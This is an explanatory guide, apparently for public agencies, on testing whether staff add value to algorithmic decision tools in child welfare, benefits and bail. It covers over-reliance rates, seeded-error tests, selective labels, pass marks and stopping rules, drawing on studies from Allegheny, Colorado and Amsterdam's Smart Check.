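A swap makes a difference only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. Among 500 identical pairs, 23 met both conditions, and in 21 of those the doctor had admitted the patient who went on to have a serious problem and sent the other home. A split of 21 to 2 is very unlikely to be luck, but the 5 to 1 split with only 100 pairs could be.

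Comparing accuracy alone would have missed what the doctors knew. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%. An agency that saw only these figures might have automated the decision and lost the doctors' knowledge.

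Identical cases are rare when a model has hundreds of inputs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases so that no model of a chosen type predicts outcomes within a group much better than the group's average does. They then test whether human judgement helps within each group. In an experiment with chest X-rays, human judgement improved predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients. Staff knowledge in a public agency may also be concentrated in certain cases, so an overall test could understate its value in those cases.

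### When the gap has another cause

The figures of 40% and 10% can arise even if staff know nothing extra. Suppose the bad outcome is removal of the child by the county. Staff investigate the 80 families they worry about, and 40% of investigations lead to removal, whichever family is investigated. Of the families they leave alone, 10% lose a child after a later report. Staff who picked the 80 families at random would then produce the same table. An Allegheny screener raised this problem with the outcome the tool itself predicts, noting that county involvement increases the risk of removal because only the county can remove children.

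The effect can also hide what staff know. Suppose the outcome is injury, and 32 of the 80 children would have been hurt without help, but help after the investigation protects 24 of them. Only 8 are then hurt, or 10%, the same share as in the other group, so the test shows no difference even though staff were right to worry.

An agency can reduce this problem by asking a second officer, who has no say in the case, to listen to the call and record her view. It then compares outcomes only among cases that received the same decision. Her worry can't have caused the outcome, since nobody acted on it. (Trials that measure how a tool affects children themselves are covered in the next section.)

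A different problem arises when the agency sees outcomes for only some cases. Suppose the bad outcome is a finding of neglect, which requires an investigation. Staff investigated all 80 families they worried about but only 30 of the other 120, and found neglect in 12 of those 30. Counting the remaining 90 families as safe gives 12 out of 120, or 10%. Counting only the 30 they investigated gives 12 out of 30, or 40%, the same share as among the families staff worried about. The true share for all 120 could be anything from 10%, if none of the 90 had neglected a child, to 85%, if all of them had.

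Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume staff see nothing relevant that the model lacks. An agency can't rely on that assumption when it is testing whether staff do see something more. It needs an outcome it can observe for everyone, such as hospital treatment for an injury, or a random sample of the cases that staff would have closed. If staff had chosen the 30 families at random, 40% would be a fair though rough estimate for all 120, and the gap would disappear. But random investigations intrude on families whom nobody has reason to suspect, so checking existing records is better where that would answer the question.

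This was less of a problem in the emergency room study. A separate specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether patients the doctors sent home came back within 30 days.

Staff may also be good at predicting their colleagues' prejudices. Suppose the 80 families they worry about are all poor and the other 120 are not. Children come to harm at the same rate in both groups, 8 in the first and 12 in the second, but investigators also remove 24 other children from the poor families because they mistake poverty for neglect. If the records count both harm and removals as bad outcomes, they show 32 among the 80 families and 12 among the 120. Staff worry predicts the removals very well but does not predict harm.

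Comparing families with similar incomes and backgrounds would reveal this. If worry no longer predicts the outcome among poor families, staff were probably responding to poverty. If it still does, prejudice against the poor can't be the whole explanation, although the agency should repeat the test with an outcome that depends less on its staff's opinions. Some staff recognise this risk. One Allegheny screener thought the score could help with cases such as a dirty house, where a worker may be unsure whether her concern is a moral judgement.

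A gap that remains after these checks is good evidence that staff know something useful, and the coded reasons help to identify it. Suppose the most common reason is that a new adult has moved in. The agency divides the 200 cases by whether this had happened and repeats the comparison in each group. If the cases that worried staff now turn out as well as the others, the new adult explains the original gap. If a gap remains, staff also knew something else relevant.

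### Adding the fact or leaving it to staff

Adding a missing fact to the model may improve its predictions very little, even when the fact is informative by itself. Holstein and colleagues removed three inputs from a model of house prices, each of which predicted prices well by itself. Restoring the rating of a house's materials and finish raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but restoring the type of heating raised it by less than 1 point because the other inputs already carried most of the same information. An agency should therefore collect a new fact for a few hundred cases and measure the gain in accuracy before it changes the forms for everybody.

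The agency should also count the people whose privacy would be affected by collecting more data. Suppose a county receives 10,000 reports a year and wants to record every adult who lives with or regularly visits the child. At four adults per report, it would collect data on up to 40,000 people, most of them not accused of anything. If this corrected 2% of decisions, the county would record up to 200 people for each decision it improved. Officers would get much of the benefit with far less intrusion if they asked about visitors only when a call gave them a reason to. Checking whether a father already in the data is in prison involves fewer people and is easier to justify.

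Language models make it technically easier to use the free text in call notes as an input. This avoids asking new questions, but it makes something a family told a social worker in confidence part of a score. People who know this may say less. The model may also misread the notes, as happened with the Canadian child welfare records, and staff may start writing them with the score in mind.

Facts that are rare, sensitive or hard to define, such as a caller's motive, are often better left to staff, who then need to know that the model lacks them. Holstein and colleagues tested notices about such gaps on 664 people, who predicted house prices with a model's help and could see three facts that the model lacked. One group received no notice, another received one at the start and a third received one with every house. Repeated notices changed how people combined the model's prediction with the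 extra facts, but did not significantly improve accuracy. All three groups beat the model, by nearly $18,000 per house on average. Among less experienced people, those who received a notice only at the start did worse than those who received none.

Participants saw only eight facts about each house and could learn from the true prices during practice, so reminders might help more on a busy hotline. But an agency cannot assume from this experiment that listing missing facts in the training manual will be enough. The agency should test the reminder like any other part of the screen, and make sure that staff can act on a missing fact without being penalized for overriding the tool.

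Adding inputs won't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. In Allegheny, the designers chose a two-year target to balance the staff's focus on immediate danger. That aim is reasonable, and some staff were open to it but didn't know how to weigh long-term risk when a child seemed safe today. Others thought long-term risk had no place in the decision. The county's leaders have to settle this disagreement, because it is about what the hotline is for. If they want staff to judge immediate danger, they should change the target or use the score for something else, such as deciding which families to offer long-term support.

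An agency can reverse Alur's test to find out whether the tool is worth keeping. The agency takes cases that staff judged alike before seeing the score and checks whether the score still predicts the outcome. Suppose staff were equally worried about 150 cases, and 20 of the 75 with higher scores turned out badly, compared with 19 of the 75 with lower scores. The score seems to add nothing to what staff already know, but with so few cases the true gap could still be as large as 15 percentage points. If the gap stays close to zero in a much larger sample, after the same checks for selective labels and the effects of the decision itself, the agency should stop using the score for that decision.

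## Measuring decision quality and whether staff catch errors

Staff can make poor decisions with an algorithm even when they have information it lacks, so a trial has to measure the quality of their decisions. This is easy when records show the right answer, such as whether a claimant had a job on a given date. But most public decisions can't be checked this way. For example, two competent officers can read the same file and disagree about whether a claimant had a good reason to resign.

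### Four substitutes for an answer key

In a blind review, experienced colleagues decide a sample of cases afresh. They don't know what the first officer decided, whether she had the tool or what it recommended. Hiding the recommendation is important because it could sway the reviewers as easily as the officer. Reviewers make mistakes too, which makes a tool's effect look smaller than it is. For a yes-or-no decision, if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the officers':

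measured difference = true difference × (2 × reviewers' accuracy − 1)

If a tool raises officers' accuracy from 85% to 95% and reviewers are right 90% of the time, the reviewers will agree with 78% of the unaided decisions and 86% of the assisted ones. A gain of 10 percentage points then looks like 8. The problem is smaller if two people review each case and a third settles their disagreements.

An agency can also give the same case to several officers and measure how often they agree. Consistency is valuable in itself, but a tool can produce it by leading officers to make the same mistake. Suppose seven of ten officers working without the tool correctly grant a claim and three refuse it. A random pair of them would agree 53% of the time. If the tool wrongly recommends refusal and all ten follow it, agreement rises to 100% even though all ten decisions are wrong.

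Appeals provide a judgement from outside the office, but only on the cases people contest. Suppose that out of 1,000 refusals made without the tool, 200 people appeal and 80 win, while out of 1,000 made with it, 100 appeal and 50 win. The drop in overturned refusals from 80 to 50 suggests better decisions, but the success rate of appeals has risen from 40% to 50%. The decisions may have improved, or the new letters may be so confusing that fewer people realise they can appeal. To find out, the agency has to review a random sample of the refusals nobody contested. It also needs to review some grants, because people rarely appeal against payments they should not have received.

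Later outcomes, such as an injury to a child, are closest to what the agency cares about, but they are slow to appear, and a sound decision can still turn out badly. This makes them useful for comparing large groups of cases but weak evidence about any single decision. It helps if the outcome is something the agency doesn't decide itself, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Each of these measures can mislead in a different way, so an agency should use at least two. Blind review is usually the best one to start with because it gives results within weeks and covers grants as well as refusals.

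### Reliance as a pair of rates

Once reviewers have settled the right answers, the agency can express over-reliance and under-reliance as rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and staff reject 5% of its right answers and catch 40% of its wrong ones.

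| | Staff accept | Staff reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Algorithm wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The under-reliance rate is 5% and the over-reliance rate is 60%. Staff and algorithm together are right in 855 + 40 = 895 cases, fewer than the 900 the algorithm gets right alone. Although staff are eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, there are nine times as many right answers to reject by mistake. They improve on the algorithm only if:

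share of wrong answers caught > share of right answers rejected × accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

If an algorithm is right 90% of the time and staff reject 5% of its right answers, they must catch more than 45% of its mistakes to improve on it (5% × 0.9 / 0.1 = 45%). This requirement becomes harder to meet as algorithms improve. At the same 5% rejection rate, staff cannot improve on an algorithm that is right more than about 95% of the time, even if they catch every mistake.

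This doesn't necessarily mean the agency should remove the staff, because counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight. If the 40 mistakes staff caught were wrongful refusals, the 45 they added were wrongful grants, and the agency considers a wrongful refusal twice as harmful, then staff prevented 80 units of harm and caused 45. An agency should agree on such weights before the trial, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose ones that favour the result it wanted.

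The agency also needs to know how many cases staff get right without the tool. If they get 880 right unaided, the tool has improved their decisions, even though staff using it still get fewer right than the algorithm alone.

Accepting a wrong recommendation also doesn't prove that the tool misled the officer. In 50 of the 60 cases above, she might have made the same mistake by herself. If officers record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, the agency can count how often they give up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. This measures the harm the tool does much better than counting every wrong recommendation they accept. Without provisional decisions, the agency needs a comparison group that works on the same questions unaided. Nava's trial used such a group to show how much damage wrong chatbot answers did.

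### Planting errors to see who notices

Agencies often can't calculate an over-reliance rate from ordinary cases because they don't know which recommendations were wrong. The Colorado adjudicators edited most of the drafts they received, but those edits could not show how many mistakes they had missed. Testers can solve this problem by seeding errors, because they then know where the mistakes are.

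The planted mistakes should resemble the algorithm's own. A tester collects real errors from the test on past cases, such as a summary that leaves out a hospital admission or a recommendation based on an old address, and copies them into the output for files where reviewers have agreed on the right answer. Officers should know that the trial includes some errors, but not how many or where. For each error, the log records whether the officer opened the source document, whether she changed the decision and what reason she gave. The reason is needed because an officer may overturn a wrong refusal out of sympathy for the claimant without noticing the error.

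A sandbox trial is the natural place to plant errors and see whether staff catch them. Planting errors in live work is defensible only if the software blocks the decision from going out until a second person has corrected it.

If every fourth recommendation is wrong, officers will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work, and the test will overstate how well they catch errors. Keeping errors rare makes the test realistic but means it needs more cases. Suppose 20 officers each decide 100 cases, of which 5 contain a seeded error. If they catch 40 of the 100 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 50%, and the range is wider if catch rates vary a lot between officers.

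The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. An officer who rejects 40% of outputs at random will catch about 40% of the seeded errors. The agency should therefore also report how often staff in the same trial reject outputs without seeded errors.

A perfect result also proves less than it seems to. If each case has a chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n unrelated cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is given by:

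(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. In an agency that makes 50,000 decisions a year, that would mean 1,500 failures a year. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agency would need 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among the first 100 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to nearly 5%.

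The same rule applies when staff catch every seeded error. If they catch 30 out of 30, they might still miss 10% in the long run. If only three officers handled those 30 errors, the result is very weak evidence of how well their colleagues would do.

### Comparing staff, algorithm and both together

The 1,000-case example assumes that someone can establish the right answer for every case. That is often impossible when the right answer depends on what people do later. A judge who requires cash bail never finds out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it.

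*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., PNAS, 2025) shows how a randomised trial can avoid part of this problem. In the trial, the decision-maker sees the algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The researchers compare the decision-maker alone, the decision-maker with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who goes on to offend, or demands bail from someone who would not have offended without it.

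An invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each group shows how the method works.

| | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no offence | 560 | 590 |
| Released without bail, offended | 140 | 150 |
| Bail required | 300 | 260 |

Wrong releases rose by 10. Nobody knows how many of the people who had to pay bail would not have offended if released. But because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number, N, of people who would not offend if released. The judge alone required bail needlessly from N − 560 of them, and the judge with the algorithm from N − 590. Whatever N is, needless bail fell by 30, so wrong decisions fell by 20 overall. If the court considers a wrong release three times as bad as needless bail, however, the two changes cancel out.

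The method relies on several assumptions. The assignment must be random, or as good as random once the researchers allow for known differences. The recommendation must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision, which would not hold if, for example, a defendant behaved differently after learning his score. Seeing recommendations in some cases also must not change how the judge decides the others. This last assumption is the most doubtful in an office where staff use a tool every day, because Wang and Baiocchi's work suggests that habits carry over.

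Evaluating the algorithm alone is harder. If it would have released 100 people from whom the judge demanded bail, anywhere from none to all of them might have offended. The researchers can therefore calculate only a range for the algorithm's performance, but that is enough for a comparison if the whole range is better or worse than the alternative. The method also works for algorithms that weren't in the trial, so an agency could use old trial data to assess a newer model.

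Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a live trial of a pretrial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with an algorithm, whether the risk assessment or a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. The trial covered only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general, but it shows that a court can run such a comparison in real cases.

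### A live trial that measured harm to children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022, before the county made its tool available for every family. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a random selection of households, they could open a removal-risk score for each child, like the one in Douglas County. The teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of their discussions of these households.

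A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. In a trial of a similar tool at another agency around the same time, the teams that saw the score were instead chosen each day, so the more often a family was reported, the more likely it was that staff had seen its score at least once. That makes it hard to compare what later happened to the children in these families.

The researchers used statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the county's own decisions, to measure harm. Their index combined six kinds of visit, including visits for injuries, avoidable emergency visits and visits related to drugs or alcohol.

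| Measure | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034, or 21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.88 points, or about 60% | 0.004 |

A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so the average improvement is about a ninth of that gap.

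These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers preregistered the six components of the index, but not how they combined them or the analysis of the worst 1%. A plain count of harm-related visits fell by 13% (p = 0.1). The data on the index are consistent with anything from almost no effect to twice the estimated effect. However, all six components moved in the right direction. The score was also temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children in the assisted group, and those children did about as well as the unassisted group, as one would expect if the score helped the others.

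A pilot that only counted how often staff followed the score would have missed these effects. Teams investigated different children, including more of those who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, but the share of reports they investigated did not change, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed since. This explanation is plausible because the gains were concentrated in complicated reports, but it comes from looking for patterns afterwards.

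Legal and practical constraints prevented the trial from including a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers with the tool would have done better than the algorithm alone. That estimate depends on their modelling, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison between the trial's two groups.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A fault in Allegheny County's tool created something close to a seeded-error test on real reports. Between August 2016 and December 2017, after the tool was deployed, database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's actual records, so screeners saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff decided.

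Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

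The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. Staff investigated 66% of reports when the screen showed the flag that made investigation the default, and 57% when that flag appeared by mistake. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation anyway, so the 57% is not simply an over-reliance rate. In a follow-up with a somewhat different sample, De-Arteaga and colleagues found only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. These seemed less likely than similar reports to lead to services for the family, which may be a sign of automation bias, but 41 reports are too few to be sure.

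The follow-up also found that the fault did not occur at random. Families with understated scores may have been at higher risk to begin with. The comparison therefore shows that staff used more than the displayed score, but not exactly how much this improved their decisions.

A "wrong" score here also means one the tool calculated from faulty data. Staff could still see the correct records in another system, and many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. It is probably easier to notice a score that doesn't fit a family's history than a correctly calculated score that is a bad prediction. New staff who have only worked with the tool might do worse at both. An agency should plant both types of error and include recent recruits in the test.

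### Racial gaps with and without staff

The number of errors staff catch doesn't show who benefits. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined Allegheny's decisions before and after the tool went into service. They compared these decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

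| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Algorithm alone (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The fall from 20 points to 9 is a good argument against letting the algorithm decide alone. It is little help in judging whether the county was right to introduce the tool, which never decided alone. The relevant change for that question is from 11.3 to 9, which is much smaller and could have other causes, since the two figures come from different years. The gap narrowed because investigations of white children rose by more, not because staff investigated fewer Black children.

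The size of the gap depends on the method. A cut-off of 15 gives nearly the largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but staff had a smaller gap than the algorithm at every cut-off in that range. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the total number of investigations the same and found a gap of 15 points for the algorithm alone. In their data, the gap for staff was about 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. They found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one race than for the other. Staff reduced the algorithm's gap by weighing other factors, such as the allegation.

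Equal rates of investigation would not prove that the decisions were right, because children in one group may be in greater danger. Accuracy is also difficult to measure. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. The algorithm does better than staff on outcomes of this kind, which is unsurprising because its developers trained it to predict them, while staff were often judging immediate safety.

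Several screeners told the researchers that they allowed for bias in who gets reported. In one case, a fifteen-year-old white boy had not seen a dentist for five years and needed nine root canals. A caseworker believed the dentist had not reported the family because they were white. Whether or not she was right, a score cannot correct for bias that keeps a family from being reported at all.

### A natural experiment with weak records

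Because of a technical limitation, teams in another large county in the western United States could see a risk score in their morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, use this difference to study the tool after its deployment in December 2021. They report that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to choose a gentler form of assessment for some of the rest. They found no such change for high-risk families, and the effects faded with time.

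According to the working paper's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived. The abstract nevertheless describes this comparison, a design that sounds nearly as good as a randomised trial. The abstract also describes about 130,000 observations, but the main analysis uses 6,845. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different reports, and the morning teams investigated 48% of theirs, compared with 37% in the afternoon.

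Some of the results contradict each other. The main analysis suggests that using the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families, but in the raw figures, teams investigated 46% of reports when they used it and 39% when they didn't. One table links the tool to fewer repeat reports within two years, and another to more. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so she is not impartial about this kind of software. The fading effect is believable because other tools have shown it, but this paper is not good evidence for it.

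The county could have got a much better answer with little extra effort by randomly choosing the sessions in which staff saw the score and reliably recording when each session took place.

### Results by group and by worker

An average catch rate can hide a group that the safeguard doesn't protect. Suppose that of the 100 wrong recommendations in the earlier example, 80 concern employees and 20 concern self-employed claimants. Staff catch 38 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. The overall rate is still 40%, but it is 48% for employees and only 10% for the self-employed. An agency should report the two reliance rates for each legally protected group and for each type of case where it expects trouble.

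Differences between groups are hard to measure when the groups are small. Grimon and Mills estimated that the tool cut the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others by half or more, but the changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result that came from a software error. Grimon and Mills also found that without the tool, Black children with low scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-scoring children, and that the tool largely removed this difference. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. An agency can include more files from small groups in a sandbox trial, whereas a live pilot is limited to the cases that arrive.

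Staff may also accept advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that were not part of any deployment. Participants considered an invented decision about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert when other information pointed the other way. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this. Participants also followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence.

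The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect may wear off, so checks should continue even after a good result.

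These experiments compared advice from software with advice from people. Participants may have trusted both too much, so the results don't show that people are immune to bad advice from software. The comparison suits an agency that is replacing a human adviser with an algorithm, but not one that is adding advice where there was none.

Differences between workers also matter, because an overall catch rate of 40% could mean that every officer catches 40% of errors, or that half of them catch 70% and half catch 10%. In the first case, the agency should probably change the screen or the workload. In the second, a claimant's protection would depend on which officer opened the file, and the agency could learn what the better half do differently.

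The two kinds of difference can combine. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention widened after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black than for white defendants. A statewide average would have shown neither pattern.

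Five seeded errors per officer are far too few to rank individuals. If all 20 officers had the same 40% chance of catching each error, one or two would miss all five by chance. The agency should use individual results to see how widely officers vary, and give more test cases to anyone with a worrying result before drawing conclusions about them.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies put staff in very different situations and often measured different things.

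| Study | When | What staff had besides the output | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Live trial before general release | Caller's account, family records, team discussion | Harm to children |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Live randomised trial | Court file and hearing | Correct bail decisions |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | After deployment | Caller's account, family records | Response to wrong scores |
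| Cheng and colleagues | After deployment | Caller's account, family records | Racial gap in investigations |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | After deployment | Caller's account, family records, team discussion | Investigations and their type |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Experiments outside any deployment | A short written scenario | Following advice |

Whether staff catch errors probably depends a good deal on what they know apart from the output. Child welfare workers hear an allegation that the model doesn't receive, so they have grounds for overruling the model. People given a short written scenario have little to go on except the advice and a few facts.

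Whether staff catch errors also depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias comes largely from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where people diagnose a problem that already exists. Research on the opposite tendency, ignoring good advice after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, comes mostly from tasks in which people predict what others will do. An officer who checks a claim against payroll records is diagnosing, while a screener who judges a child's future risk is predicting. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that staff who resist a risk score will be equally careful with a summary of a file.

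Time pressure and complexity tend to increase over-reliance, while having to answer for a decision reduces it. The teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had at most about 15 minutes per report, but they discussed it together. A benefits officer may have less time and nobody to ask. High stakes could reduce or increase over-reliance, since fear of missing an abused child may make staff read a file more carefully or make them less willing to overrule a high score.

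None of these explanations has been properly tested, because the studies differ in too many ways at once. An agency can test the ones that matter to it within its own trial. For instance, it could give officers the same seeded errors under two time limits, the one managers have promised and the one staff actually work to in a busy week. If officers catch 60% of the errors under the first limit but 25% under the second, the agency should use 25% when it estimates how many people the tool will harm.

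## Deciding whether to deploy

After a trial, an agency still has to judge whether the results justify using the system. If a tool saves nine minutes a case but staff catch only a third of its mistakes, managers with a backlog will probably emphasize the time saved. An agency can guard against this by writing down before the trial which results would be good enough to deploy the system, which would end the trial early, and who will decide.

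### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark should follow from the harm the agency wants to avoid. Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year, and staff working unaided wrongly refuse 1.6% of them, or 800. In a test on past cases, a new tool wrongly recommends refusal in 4% of claims, which would be 2,000 a year. If the agency wants no more wrongful refusals than it has now, staff can miss at most 800 of those 2,000:

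lowest acceptable catch rate = 1 − 1.6 / 4 = 60%

The mark should really be a little higher, because staff will also refuse some claims that the tool rightly recommended granting.

The agency has to allow for chance too. If staff catch 42 of 60 seeded errors (70%), their true rate could plausibly be as low as 58%. Under a cautious rule, a system passes only if the whole plausible range meets the required rate. If the required rate falls within the range, the agency needs more cases, and if nobody is willing to collect them, the result should count as a failure.

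The results might look like this after a sandbox trial in which 40 officers made 2,000 decisions with the tool, 200 of them on claims with a seeded wrongful refusal.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result (plausible range) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per case, including rework | At least 5 minutes saved | 9 minutes (6 to 12) | Pass |
| Knowledge test | At least 80% of officers pass | 38 of 40 (83% to 99%) | Pass |
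| Cases with a missing variable that matters | At most 5% | 10 of 400 checked (1.2% to 4.6%) | Pass |
| Wrongful refusals caught | At least 60% | 70 of 200 (28% to 42%) | Fail |
| Gap in wrong decisions between native speakers and others | At most 5 points | 3 points (0 to 6) | Unclear |

If the tool were deployed, staff would miss 65% of its 2,000 wrong recommendations. The office would wrongly refuse about 1,300 people a year, 500 more than it does now, and save 7,500 hours of staff time. The tool passed three of its five tests, but a good result on one measure shouldn't make up for a failure on another, because the saved hours do nothing for the extra 500 people.

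The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) advises children's services in English councils to set success criteria while designing a tool. For predictive tools, it also advises setting thresholds for accuracy, including accuracy for different demographic groups. It gives no figures because the right level depends on the decision. For example, overlooking a child who needs protection is likely to do more harm than overlooking one with less urgent needs.

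### When to stop early

A live pilot also needs stopping rules, which set the conditions for ending it early. Some events should end it at once, such as a refusal letter sent without an officer's approval. Other rules depend on how often something happens. Suppose the agency can accept wrongful refusals in 2% of cases and decides to stop if it finds four or more in the first 50 cases. A system with a 2% rate of wrongful refusals would trigger this rule about 2% of the time, while one with a 10% rate would trigger it 75% of the time. The agency should apply a similar rule to later batches, because a system with a 10% rate would still pass the first batch a quarter of the time.

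Stopping early because the results look good is riskier. If the tool makes no difference and the agency tests for an improvement five times during the trial, accepting the usual 5% risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. An agency that wants to be able to declare success early has to set a stricter threshold for each check.

### Who decides, and what they can decide

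One named person should decide whether to deploy the system and sign the decision. That person needs the authority to refuse, and should not be the project's manager or anyone whose budget already includes the expected savings. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for police forces in England and Wales, makes the chief constable responsible for deciding whether the benefits justify the risks. The Department for Education gives the decision to senior leaders in children's services, and advises councils to have experts outside the project team validate the tool first.

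The agency should publish a report before the system goes into general use. The report should include the original pass marks, the results with their ranges, the software version, any changes made during the trial and any staff objections. The agency should also report a failed trial, because otherwise another agency may buy the same system. The College of Policing asks police forces to send it their evaluations whatever the outcome.

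A system that passes everything can go into general use. If it passes but the evidence comes from only two or three offices, the agency should deploy it in stages, adding a few offices at a time and keeping the stopping rules in force. If it fails for a reason the agency can identify, the agency should redesign and retest it. The benefits tool failed in this way, so the agency might drop the recommendation, keep the summary of the file, and see whether officers then notice more of the mistakes.

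A retest needs new seeded errors and officers who haven't seen the old ones. The agency should also limit the number of retests, because a bad system will eventually pass by luck. If an unimproved system has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 23% chance in five.

Abandoning the system is the right outcome if the agency can't find the cause of the failure, or if fixing it would cost more than the system saves. Agencies seem to find this hard, and courts have sometimes done it for them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes two examples. A Dutch court halted SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In Idaho, a court found that the state's algorithm for setting disabled people's care budgets was unconstitutional and "arbitrary".

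### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications, after its own pilot and without a court order. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

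The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and whether she had received benefits before. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice that had influenced those investigations.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. The city removed age and some other variables in response but continued with the project. The elected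 city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

### What the bias tests found

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests in detail. The journalists wrote their own analyses, and the city ran them on its data and returned the totals. Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

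Whether the model looked biased depended on the measure. These are the figures for the original version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
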